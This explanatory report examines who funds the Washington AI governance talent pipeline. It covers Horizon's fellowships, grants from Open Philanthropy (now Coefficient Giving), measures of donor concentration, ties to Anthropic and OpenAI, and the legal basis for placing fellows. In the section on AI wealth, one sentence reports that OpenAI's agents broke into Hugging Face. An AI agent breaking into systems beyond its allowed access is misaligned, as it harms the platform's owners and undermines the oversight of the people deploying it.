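# Philanthropic funding concentration in the AI governance talent pipeline

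## What is the AI governance talent pipeline, and why do private donors pay for it?

The AI governance talent pipeline is the chain of courses, fellowships, think-tank posts and placements through which people come to work on AI policy. In Washington, nonprofits recruit people who understand the technology, teach them how policymaking works, help them find a position in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, and pay their salaries while they work there. Much of the money comes from one couple: Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist.

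Critics call the result a coordinated influence network that puts people with one view of AI's dangers beside the officials who write the rules. Defenders say that government lacked expertise and that nobody else would pay to supply it. Even without coordination, many officials may make the same mistakes if they draw their ideas about AI from the same source.

### From a workshop to a government job

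An engineer with no experience of politics may first encounter the pipeline through a workshop or short course. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, does a good deal of this early work. In an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon had run a weekend in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center for people considering careers in biosecurity policy, along with webinars on what policy work is like, campus talks and one-to-one career coaching. He thought these activities had reached a few hundred people in about a year.

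The next stage is a fellowship, a paid term of one or two years. Horizon's fellowship begins with roughly ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on who the players in Washington are and how to write for them. Anyone with the right background can apply, and the program is advertised well beyond AI circles. Binghamton University's careers notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (summer 2026) encouraged current students and recent graduates to apply for the 2027 cohort.

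Fellows then work in a host office, which can be a congressional office, agency or think tank, while an outside body pays their salary. Think tanks, which are research organisations that write policy proposals and brief officials, are also a separate stage, because a job at one gives newcomers publications and contacts before they enter government. The order can vary, so a Horizon fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or the executive branch, or the reverse.

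The last stage is a job on the public payroll. A fellow in a Senate office may do much the same work as a regular staffer, but the Senate does not pay the fellow, and the fellowship ends after a year or two. The placement adds to the government's permanent staff only if a public body then hires the fellow.

### How short of technical people is the government?

The donor adviser Founders Pledge recommends Horizon in its profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The profile gives the usual explanation for why government lacks AI expertise: it hires slowly, outsiders find the process hard to navigate, and the private sector pays scientists and technologists much more. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Its only statistic is that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government.

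The "less than 1%" figure matches older results from the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual count of where new computing PhDs in the United States and Canada go, but it is now out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the survey's results for AI specialists. The share entering government rose from a low of 0.7% in 2021 to 1.96% in 2024, when about 63% went to industry and 32% to academia.

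Both numbers are based on very few people. The counts in Stanford HAI's chart work out to two graduates in 2021 and nine in 2024. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) lists 545 new PhDs in AI and machine learning for the academic year 2023–24, ten of whom took government jobs. One went abroad. The 1.96% is the other nine divided by the 459 graduates who stayed in the United States or Canada and whose type of employer the departments knew. Only half of the departments that received the survey answered it, and they recorded no specialty for another 545 graduates (the match is a coincidence). The percentage would change noticeably if a few graduates had made different career decisions.

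AI specialists are also fairly ordinary in this respect, since few new computing PhDs of any kind go into government. Among people who earned a US computing doctorate in 2024 and had a definite job lined up, 2.4% were going to government, according to the federal statistical table *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients* from NCSES. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, which has the newest Taulbee results, puts the share at 2.9% for 2025, or 44 of the 1,515 US-trained graduates whose type of employment was known. That figure covers all of computing, with no separate figure for AI.

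None of this shows how many AI PhDs the government needs. The survey records only a graduate's first job, so it misses people who move into public service later in their careers, and plenty of AI policy work doesn't require a doctorate (Horizon takes junior fellows straight from college). The percentage is a weak measure of the shortage, and people who quote it rely on it too much.

Departures make a stronger case. More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and health fields left federal jobs in 2025, or 14% of all such staff at the end of 2024, according to The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. At 14 research-heavy agencies, eleven left for every one who joined. The American Institute of Physics reports that total staff has fallen since January 2025 by 17% at the National Institute of Standards and Technology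 and by over 30% at the National Science Foundation, against about 10% across the federal civilian workforce. These figures cover all the sciences and do not single out AI, but the Horizon programme is small by comparison. Founders Pledge counted only "50+" placements in the programme's whole life when it wrote its profile, and Horizon had about 85 fellows and alumni, according to an advertisement for the 2026 cohort. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have the capacity in-house.

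He also doubted that pay was the only obstacle. Before Horizon he worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, where he ran a team studying the AI workforce and helped with hiring. Technical applicants with no policy experience looked risky to hire, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He had few programmes to send the rejected engineers to. He said that engineers and government hiring managers come from different cultures and do not find each other, and that a nonprofit can connect them. Horizon therefore does not try to match industry salaries. It paid most fellows $105,000 a year in 2023, partly because anyone who came for the money would leave when the fellowship ended.

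### The donors and the organisations around them

Tuna left journalism in 2010 to work out how to give away most of the couple's wealth. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and has given away more than $5 billion. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford's centre on philanthropy and civil society (Stanford PACS), she said other advisers had told the couple to follow their passions, which did not get them very far. They instead teamed up with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a project to research causes and recommend grants. The project became Open Philanthropy and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

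On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as a sign that it now advises many donors, and Tuna says it directed over $200 million from people other than herself and Moskovitz in 2025. People had come to associate the old name with the couple's money, which was partly justified. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and Good Ventures still pays for most of the grants it recommends.

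The couple and their advisers have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It draws on the ideas of the philosopher Peter Singer and has found much of its support at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. Many members believe that people in the future matter enough to justify spending now to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) describes Open Philanthropy as a major supporter of the movement and an early backer of AI safety, to which it has given over $580 million.

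The movement also sends people into the pipeline. Its opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy" and described it as a way to build "career capital" and test one's fit for the work. This is evidence that the movement recruits for the fellowship, but it does not show what share of fellows came through the board. The fellowship also appeared on an ordinary careers page for Binghamton students.

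Horizon began as a fellowship that Zwetsloot proposed when Open Philanthropy was already the main funder of his think tank. He had neither a registered charity nor experience of running one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project. He says that he ran it independently and that the plan was always to spin it out as a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders.

### Why pay for people?

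The donors are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction, rather than with present harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Tuna has said that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that her organisation can do more good by working on the dangers of increasingly capable systems. Its concerns include an autonomous system that designs a deadly new pathogen.

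Coefficient Giving bases its case for philanthropic funding in this area on companies' incentives. A company that advances AI is rewarded immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on other people. Companies will therefore spend too little on safety, and donors, who don't answer to shareholders or voters, can fill the gap.

This justifies paying for safety research. The main reason to pay for people as well is that findings have no effect until somebody in a position to act understands them. A committee drafting a bill has days or weeks to ask a technical question. If nobody on its staff can judge the answer, a good paper from the year before is not much help, and it is too late to train someone. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, made a version of this argument in 2024 when he looked back on the political response to ChatGPT. Without his organisation's AI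 grantees, he wrote, "fewer people with AI experience would have been positioned to help", and policymakers would have moved more slowly. Berger was assessing his own organisation's grants, so his account is better evidence of what the grants were meant to achieve than of their results.

Another reason to fund the talent pipeline is a shortage of projects to support. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff write that most of the activities they would like to support have no significant project behind them, mainly because they and other funders do not receive promising applications. A funder in that position gains little from announcing another research programme, but may gain a lot from enlarging the pool of people who could run one. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes a grant call for projects that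 bring new talent into work on AI risk, and Tuna names the talent pipeline as one of three aims in AI safety, alongside finding out what the most advanced systems can do and developing safeguards against the worst outcomes.

A donor who funds people gives up some control over the work. Someone who commissions a report knows roughly what it will be about, but a fellow in a Senate office works on whatever the fellow and the office agree on. Zwetsloot says that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Any influence the donor has must come earlier, through the choice of whom to train and what to teach them.

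### Outside-funded fellows before AI

The practice is much older than the worry about AI. The earliest program listed here began in 1953, when the American Political Science Association sent its first class of fellows to Congress, according to the association's *History of the Congressional Fellowship Program*. The association wanted scholars and journalists to see how a closed institution worked and then explain it to the public.

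Scientific societies took up the idea twenty years later with a different purpose. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) dates its programme to 1973, when seven fellows went to work in congressional offices. Scribner and Shoaf, who worked for the sponsoring societies, recalled in their 1977 article *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows* that the founders had two aims, nicknamed "arrogant" and "humble". The first was to supply expertise that Congress needed, and the second was to teach scientists how policy gets made, since the founders thought scientists had a lot to learn about it.

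Scribner and Shoaf described a similar shortage. They conservatively estimated that around 1971 about one in two hundred professional legislative staff had training at the level of a PhD or MD, or some twenty people in all of Congress. By 1977 there were about fifty identifiable scientists, including current fellows, former fellows and direct hires. Then as now, the fellow and the office had to agree on a placement. Scribner and Shoaf valued the first fifty fellows' labour at $1.25 million and regarded it as a public service by the scientific societies, but they also noted that the societies had a "vital stake" in legislation and were poor at making their interests known.

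About 35% of those early fellows stayed in congressional staff jobs. Scribner and Shoaf thought this close to ideal, because the fellows who returned to their laboratories served the humble purpose. Horizon, by contrast, wants as many fellows as possible to move into permanent public service, so its programme is more of a recruiting channel than the early science fellowships were meant to be.

The AAAS programme still runs on a much larger scale, with 281 fellows in its 2024–25 class and about thirty partner societies, according to AAAS's *Program History*. It is the most reasonable precedent for defenders of the AI fellowships to cite, and it shows that Congress has accepted staff on outside salaries for half a century without much alarm. But its money came from more sources than Horizon's, whose first class, in 2022, depended on Open Philanthropy. In 1977–78, twelve sponsors paid for eighteen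 AAAS fellows, so no single society can have paid for more than seven, and the sponsors represented fields as different as acoustics and mechanical engineering.

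## Who pays, and how concentrated is the money?

Open Philanthropy paid for the first class of fellows in 2022. It is harder to tell how much the rest of the AI governance talent pipeline depends on Open Philanthropy, because Good Ventures and its grant recipients each report by their own tax year, and some of the money passes through accounts that keep the donor's name out of the filings.

### The main grants

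Open Philanthropy funded the first class in January 2022, recommending $2,869,940 for fifteen fellows, some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme, or about $191,000 a fellow. Five fellows went to government offices, including a senator's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar bodies, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Zwetsloot's former employer.

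Much larger sums went to the think tanks themselves. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) adds up several of them. Other figures come from Good Ventures' tax returns, which several websites republish, including Grantable and Kindora, both under the title *Good Ventures Foundation*. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives the exact size of a recent award to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

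| Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch of the think tank | Politico |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support | Politico |
| 2022 | First fellowship class | $2.87 million | Training, salaries, some host costs | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022–23 | Horizon | $11.84 million | General support | Grantable |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI | Politico |
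| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| 2023–24 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $1.9 million | Not stated | Grantable |
| November 2025 | Redwood Research | $36.57 million | Technical AI safety research | TNW |
| "2026" | RAND | $2.5 million and $2 million | General support | Kindora |
| "2026" | Center for Responsible Innovation | $3 million | General support | Kindora |
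| "2026" | Centre for the Governance of AI | $2.5 million | General support | Kindora |
| "2026" | University of Oxford | $1.68 million | Technical AI governance programme | Kindora |

Kindora dates the payments in the last rows to 2026, but some may be a year or more older, because the same list includes money for a research training cohort of winter 2024–25. The RAND figures also differ between sources. Politico reported $5.5 million and $10 million in the spring of 2023, while GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, another copy of the returns, lists $10.5 million and $10 million. The extra $5 million could be a later addition to the first grant, but neither source explains it.

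The table includes Redwood for scale, since it does technical research and does not train people for policy work. Its one grant is about three times what Good Ventures gave Horizon. Excluding Redwood, the table totals roughly $141 million, of which CSET received $97 million. Most of the money for the Washington part of the pipeline therefore went to one think tank, and the fellowships that attract most of the attention received far less.

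Organizations depend on Open Philanthropy to different degrees. It supplied almost all of CSET's money, according to Politico, and a CSET spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that it was still the largest donor. RAND is much older and has a long record of government work, so a grant of a few million dollars is useful to it but not essential. CNAS told Politico that it takes money from a broad range of sources.

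Horizon also depends much more on Good Ventures than Good Ventures does on Horizon. Good Ventures paid out $337.7 million for charitable purposes in the year to June 2023, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Its grant to Horizon was equal to about 3.5% of that amount, but made up nearly all of Horizon's first-year income.

### What share of the field is this?

Coefficient Giving's share of all philanthropic money for AI safety and governance would be the most useful number here, but it is also the hardest to establish. A November 2026 New York Times article, quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety but gives no figure. Coefficient Giving's own contribution is fairly well known because it publishes its awards. The total is harder to estimate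 because it would have to include anonymous donors, companies that pay for policy work out of their own budgets, and foundations whose AI funding is mixed with their other spending.

Some of the other large funders are publicly known. TNW reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the charitable arm of the company behind ChatGPT, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year across several causes, one of which overlaps with AI safety. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pays for policy advocacy directly. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has financed his own network in Washington. The Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another funder until FTX collapsed in late 2022, leaving grantees facing demands to return money. The collapse showed the risk of relying on very few donors, and it removed one of the alternatives to Open Philanthropy.

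### Horizon's income as a test case

Concentration is easier to measure for one organisation than for a field. The usual method takes each funder's share of the total, squares it, and adds up the squares:

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

C is 1 with a single funder, 0.5 with two equal funders, and 0.1 with ten equal funders. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, which is appropriate here because an organisation can survive losing a donor who gives 2% of its funding but may not survive losing one who gives 60%.

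Grantable lists thirteen grants to Horizon from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024, totaling $30.07 million. Good Ventures gave $11.84 million, the National Philanthropic Trust $7.53 million, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $6.45 million and Vanguard Charitable $3.40 million. The other seven funders gave $0.86 million between them.

Three of the four large named funders are sponsors of donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into an account at the sponsor, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor makes the grant and is listed as the giver, so the filings don't identify the person who chose Horizon. The stated purposes don't help either. The National Philanthropic Trust recorded its $7.53 million for a technology policy fellowship under "Health", and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation recorded its grant under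 "Education".

Horizon's own tax returns, which Grantable also summarises, show revenue of $11,937,990 for 2022, $4,351,283 for 2023 and $13,091,933 for 2024. The total, $29.38 million, is about $0.7 million less than the listed grants alone, so the returns do not support the whole list. Horizon also earned about $0.95 million from investments in the last two years. If revenue includes those earnings, as it normally does, the gap is about $1.6 million.

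The Silicon Valley grant probably causes the discrepancy. The list dates it to 2022, but Horizon's revenue for that year equals, to the dollar, the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which leaves no room for another $6.45 million. (The list puts the Good Ventures grant in 2023, probably because the foundation's tax year runs from July to June, as its *Return of Private Foundation* shows.) The Silicon Valley grant is also larger than Horizon's entire revenue for 2023. Horizon was not holding the money as an advance that it had yet to count as income, because its assets at the end of each year are within $0.35 million of what revenue minus spending would have left. Perhaps the money went to another body on the fellowship's behalf, or the website matched the payment to the wrong charity. It makes sense to do the sum both with and without the grant.

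Each row below is based on a different assumption about who used the donor-advised funds. In the sums, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund count as one funder.

| Who stands behind the three sponsors | C, all listed grants | C, without the Silicon Valley grant |
|---|---|---|
| Many small donors | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| One separate donor per sponsor | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| One outside donor behind all of them | 0.49 | 0.47 |
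| Moskovitz and Tuna | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The doubtful grant changes the result by about 0.1 at most. Depending on who the anonymous donors are, the result could vary by almost 0.8, from a healthy mix of funders to almost a single funder. The filings don't contain enough information to narrow that range.

For comparison, the same formula can be applied to the twelve societies that paid for the 1977–78 science fellows, counting fellows instead of dollars. C is 0.09 if the societies split the eighteen fellows as evenly as possible, and 0.19 if one society paid for seven and the others paid for one each. Horizon's C is that low only under the most generous assumption about its anonymous money.

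The three-year total also hides a change in Horizon's donors. In 2022 Horizon had one source of income, a widely known donor, and C was 1. In 2024 the list includes no grant from Good Ventures. About 95% of the grants by value came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, and hardly anybody can name the donors behind them.

Anonymous giving is common and legal, so I would not read much into it, and there are reasons to doubt the bottom row of the table. Good Ventures had given to Horizon under its own name before, so it had no obvious reason to start giving anonymously. Horizon has also attracted support from outside the couple's circle of advisers, including the recommendation from Founders Pledge. But a different donor could still have given on Coefficient Giving's advice, and the filings would look the same. Horizon could settle the matter by publishing the proportions.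 When Politico asked in 2023 what portion of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant.

### More donors, often the same adviser

Coefficient Giving has tried to depend less on the couple. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50%, and that money from outside donors had more than doubled, to over $200 million. On those round numbers, the outside share rose from about 15% to about 20%. Good Ventures still supplied roughly two thirds of the growth.

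These figures cover every cause from malaria to farm animals, and the letter gives no separate outside share for AI. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but that total also covers all causes. TNW reports that about half is a one-off allocation to global health charities.

More donors also do not always mean more decision-makers. If ten families each give a think tank $1 million because Coefficient Giving recommended it, the think tank has ten funders but only one adviser, who could end all ten grants. The formula gives a concentration of 0.1 when applied to the donors and 1 when applied to the adviser, and the second figure is the relevant one for a grantee that worries about offending its patron.

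### The donors' ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies go back almost as far as its interest in AI. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had a business link to Moskovitz, having led a $50 million investment in his software company, Asana, in 2016. Levine told Politico that the 2017 grant supported safety work and bought no equity.

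The ties to Anthropic are closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021 and served as a non-voting board observer. By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Anthropic has since hired Karnofsky.

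One of these links involves a grantee. Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET and later became chief executive of RAND, where he had discretion over both 2023 grants. In September 2023 he also became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have a say in who sits on the company's board. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial stake.

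Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from his Anthropic shares would go back into philanthropy. In early 2025 the couple moved the whole stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. The New York Times put the stake's value in the billions when Anthropic listed.

Good Ventures is the most likely owner of the Anthropic stake, but its tax returns do not confirm that or show what the stake is worth. ProPublica's copies run only to June 2024, before the transfer, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets. Kindora's summary of a newer return lists grants but mentions no Anthropic holding. Any precise figure for Good Ventures' Anthropic stake is therefore a guess about both the owner and the value.

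The transfer addresses the simplest conflict of interest, that the couple get richer when policy favours Anthropic. But if a nonprofit that funds AI policy work owns the shares, it will still have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Even so, Moskovitz has not behaved like an investor protecting his position. On the day of the listing he said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

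### The wave of AI wealth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's listing was still a plan in early September, when Berger spoke to Smith (2026) for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

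In that interview, Berger estimated new giving at "$40-ish billion" a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was restating a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed they would spend 10% a year, or $37 billion. At a 5% payout rate, the same assets would produce $18.5 billion a year. Ransohoff thinks the total could approach $100 billion if valuations double and donors spend faster.

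A small share of this money would be enough to change the AI field. If 1% of $40 billion went to AI safety and governance, that would be $400 million a year, compared with the roughly $580 million Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total up to 2025.

The money will not arrive all at once, and some may never arrive. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for spending it. About half of its employees have joined a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Most of them cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's prospectus describes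 those promises as voluntary and revocable. The founders may also have to wait up to a year before they can sell.

Employees who give through donor-advised funds can take even longer to distribute the money, because the law sets no minimum yearly payout for those accounts. Giving this way would also hide their names, so donors could be harder to identify in the next round of filings than in Horizon's.

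Anthropic itself gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. That is more than all the grants on Horizon's three-year list combined.

### Does Anthropic money add independence?

Money from Anthropic's employees makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. A think tank with a second large funder can risk annoying the first, and the new donors may well disagree with the old ones. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, and Moskovitz's remark about racing also suggests disagreement. The employees are also a large group with their own individual views. Berger says that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much of their money it will handle, and that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

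The case is weaker if the new donors all go to the same adviser. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest player at present. Berger says the two organisations share several issue areas and compare notes, and the OpenAI Foundation hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on disease.

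The new money is probably less independent of the AI industry than the old. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models, but it did not depend on how Washington treats Anthropic or OpenAI the way an Anthropic founder's does. A licensing rule that slowed Anthropic down would shrink the founder's charitable budget, and a grantee who argued for the rule would know that.

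TNW goes further, arguing that if the outside groups that scrutinize AI companies come to rely on shares in those companies, a crash would cut their budgets just when the companies were under most pressure to cut corners. One such group, Redwood Research, depends on Coefficient Giving's money and was one of two that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. The risk from a crash is more a future one than a present one, since the couple's Facebook fortune has supplied most of what Coefficient Giving has given away so far. Still, the sums can change quickly. Over Anthropic's first three trading sessions, from Thursday to Monday, its charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell from an estimated $156 billion to about $144 billion.

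Whether donors have a financial interest in AI regulation depends largely on when they sell their shares. An engineer who sells hers and spreads the money across ordinary investments no longer has a financial reason to care how regulators treat her former employer, whatever she still believes about AI. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, which grows with the company's value because the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise above a set baseline. The engineer would therefore be an independent donor to a think tank, while the fund would have a direct interest in the rules the think tank writes about.

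## How does a donor-funded technologist come to work in a legislature or agency?

Donor money reaches a government office as a fellow's salary. US law generally forbids federal officials to take a private salary for government work, and both chambers of Congress forbid private support for official business, so every such fellowship relies on an exception. Getting a placement usually takes a fellow most of a year.

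### Applying

A machine-learning engineer who wanted a post in a Senate office through Horizon's 2027 class had to apply by 30 August 2026, according to the call that Binghamton University circulated. The process includes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants had to know the technology, though "deep self-study" could count as evidence, and they needed no policy experience.

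She also had to choose a track (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and a level. Fellows typically have at least three years of full-time experience or a PhD. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added this year, typically have twelve years or more. Anyone with less experience than a fellow applies as a junior and can only go to a think tank, so Horizon does not put new graduates straight into government offices.

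Staff at the Horizon Institute for Public Service have considerable discretion over where an applicant ends up. A Horizon job advertisement describes a recruiter who holds hundreds of one-to-one conversations a year and steers people who narrowly miss one programme towards another. One alternative is an online career accelerator that runs from September to May. *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) invites, among others, mid-career professionals who need money and contacts during a 3-to-12-month move into AI policy. An engineer whom the fellowship turns down can therefore stay in the pipeline. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, though some critics doubt this.

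Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and a weak source, gives a cohort size of 27, compared with 15 in the first class. That roughly fits Horizon's own rounded count of fellows and alumni, which rose from "85+" in the call for the 2026 class to "100+" a year later. The site's total of 150 people placed does not fit Horizon's count, unless it includes people from Horizon's other programmes.

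### Training and matching

An engineer who joins the Horizon Fellowship can keep her old job from January to March, because the ten weeks of training are remote and part-time. The call for the 2026 class, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, listed AI and biosecurity policy debates among the training subjects. The 2027 call mentions the mechanics of the federal government, memo writing and policy analysis, but not the debates. Horizon may only have shortened the description, but it would be useful to know whether the course changed too, because a teacher's own opinions would matter most in a session on AI policy debates.

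Horizon fellows finish their training with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. They interview with host offices in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare. The offices make their own offers. Most fellows receive several, and nearly all find a place.

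Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Its introductions do give it some influence, since newcomers can more easily reach an office that Horizon knows well. Levine said that Open Philanthropy took no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the first year, when Horizon's founders were running the fellowship as Open Philanthropy consultants.

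Fellows have worked at the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

### Pay and length of service

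Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin, usually in the summer. Fellows in the 2026 class earn $113,000 a year and juniors $75,000. The next class will earn more. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a separate, better-paid programme that Horizon now also runs for experienced people.

| Programme | Level | Annual pay | Possible hosts |
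|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, 2026 class | Junior | $75,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellowship, 2026 class | Fellow | $113,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Fellowship, 2027 class | Junior | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellowship, 2027 class | Fellow | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Fellowship, 2027 class | Senior fellow | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| AI Rapid Response | Fellow | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Executive branch |
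| AI Rapid Response | Senior fellow | From $250,000 | Executive branch |

Horizon adds a stipend for benefits, worth $17,000 in the 2027 class. A junior fellow's term lasts six months, so a junior fellow in the 2026 class who does not renew earns about $37,500 in all. Everyone else in the main fellowship serves twelve months and may get a second term.

The Rapid Response salaries are hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's warning to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 about attracting people who come for the money. But the programme has a different purpose, which is mainly to fill a gap in AI security quickly. It is for people who can be useful in an agency from their first day, many of whom have worked in government before, and Horizon wants them to start as soon as possible.

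When the term ends, the engineer needs a new employer. The host office may hire her, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with its first AI fellow. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have gone into full-time policy or government jobs, which can include jobs at think tanks.

### Who directs the fellow, and what can the funder see?

Under Horizon's terms, the host alone supervises the fellow. The offices that answered Politico in 2023 described much the same arrangement. Senator Martin Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides and legislative staff, and the House Science Committee's fellow took direction from its policy staff. Fellows did not always work on the subject their label suggested. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research funding.

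The fellow also helps decide what she works on, in agreement with the host. A senator who hires an expert because nobody else in the office understands the subject will often follow the expert's suggestions about what to look at. Supervision by senior staff limits what a fellow can do in the senator's name, but it has less effect on which problems she raises with them.

Horizon stays in touch with fellows through occasional conversations about professional support and careers. The call for applicants doesn't mention reports to donors. Open Philanthropy knew something about how placements were going in 2023, because Levine said its spending would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose a second year. Any donor can read the fellows' profiles on Horizon's website.

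An outside employee on loan to an agency under the 1970 Act is subject to the federal law that makes it a crime to disclose confidential government information, so she could not lawfully pass such material to Horizon or a donor. No comparable restriction covers general conversations about which bills are advancing and who is undecided, and these are common in Washington.

### The 1970 Act covers agencies

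The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows at federal agencies, but it does not cover fellows in House and Senate offices. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the Act applies to assignments at a "Federal agency". Congress defined that term to include executive agencies, military departments, courts and a short list of legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and House and Senate offices are not on the list. Politico reported in 2023 that the Act also covers Capitol Hill, and Fortune (2023) and the Washington Examiner (2025) repeated the error.

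The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the short list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. A senator's office is hard to describe as an agency, and the list was still the same in June 2026.

Congress originally intended the Act to build closer ties between federal, state and local government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). It added nonprofits in 1978. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon could plausibly meet that test. The agency that wants the person certifies the nonprofit, and then the agency, the nonprofit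 and the person sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend for two more.

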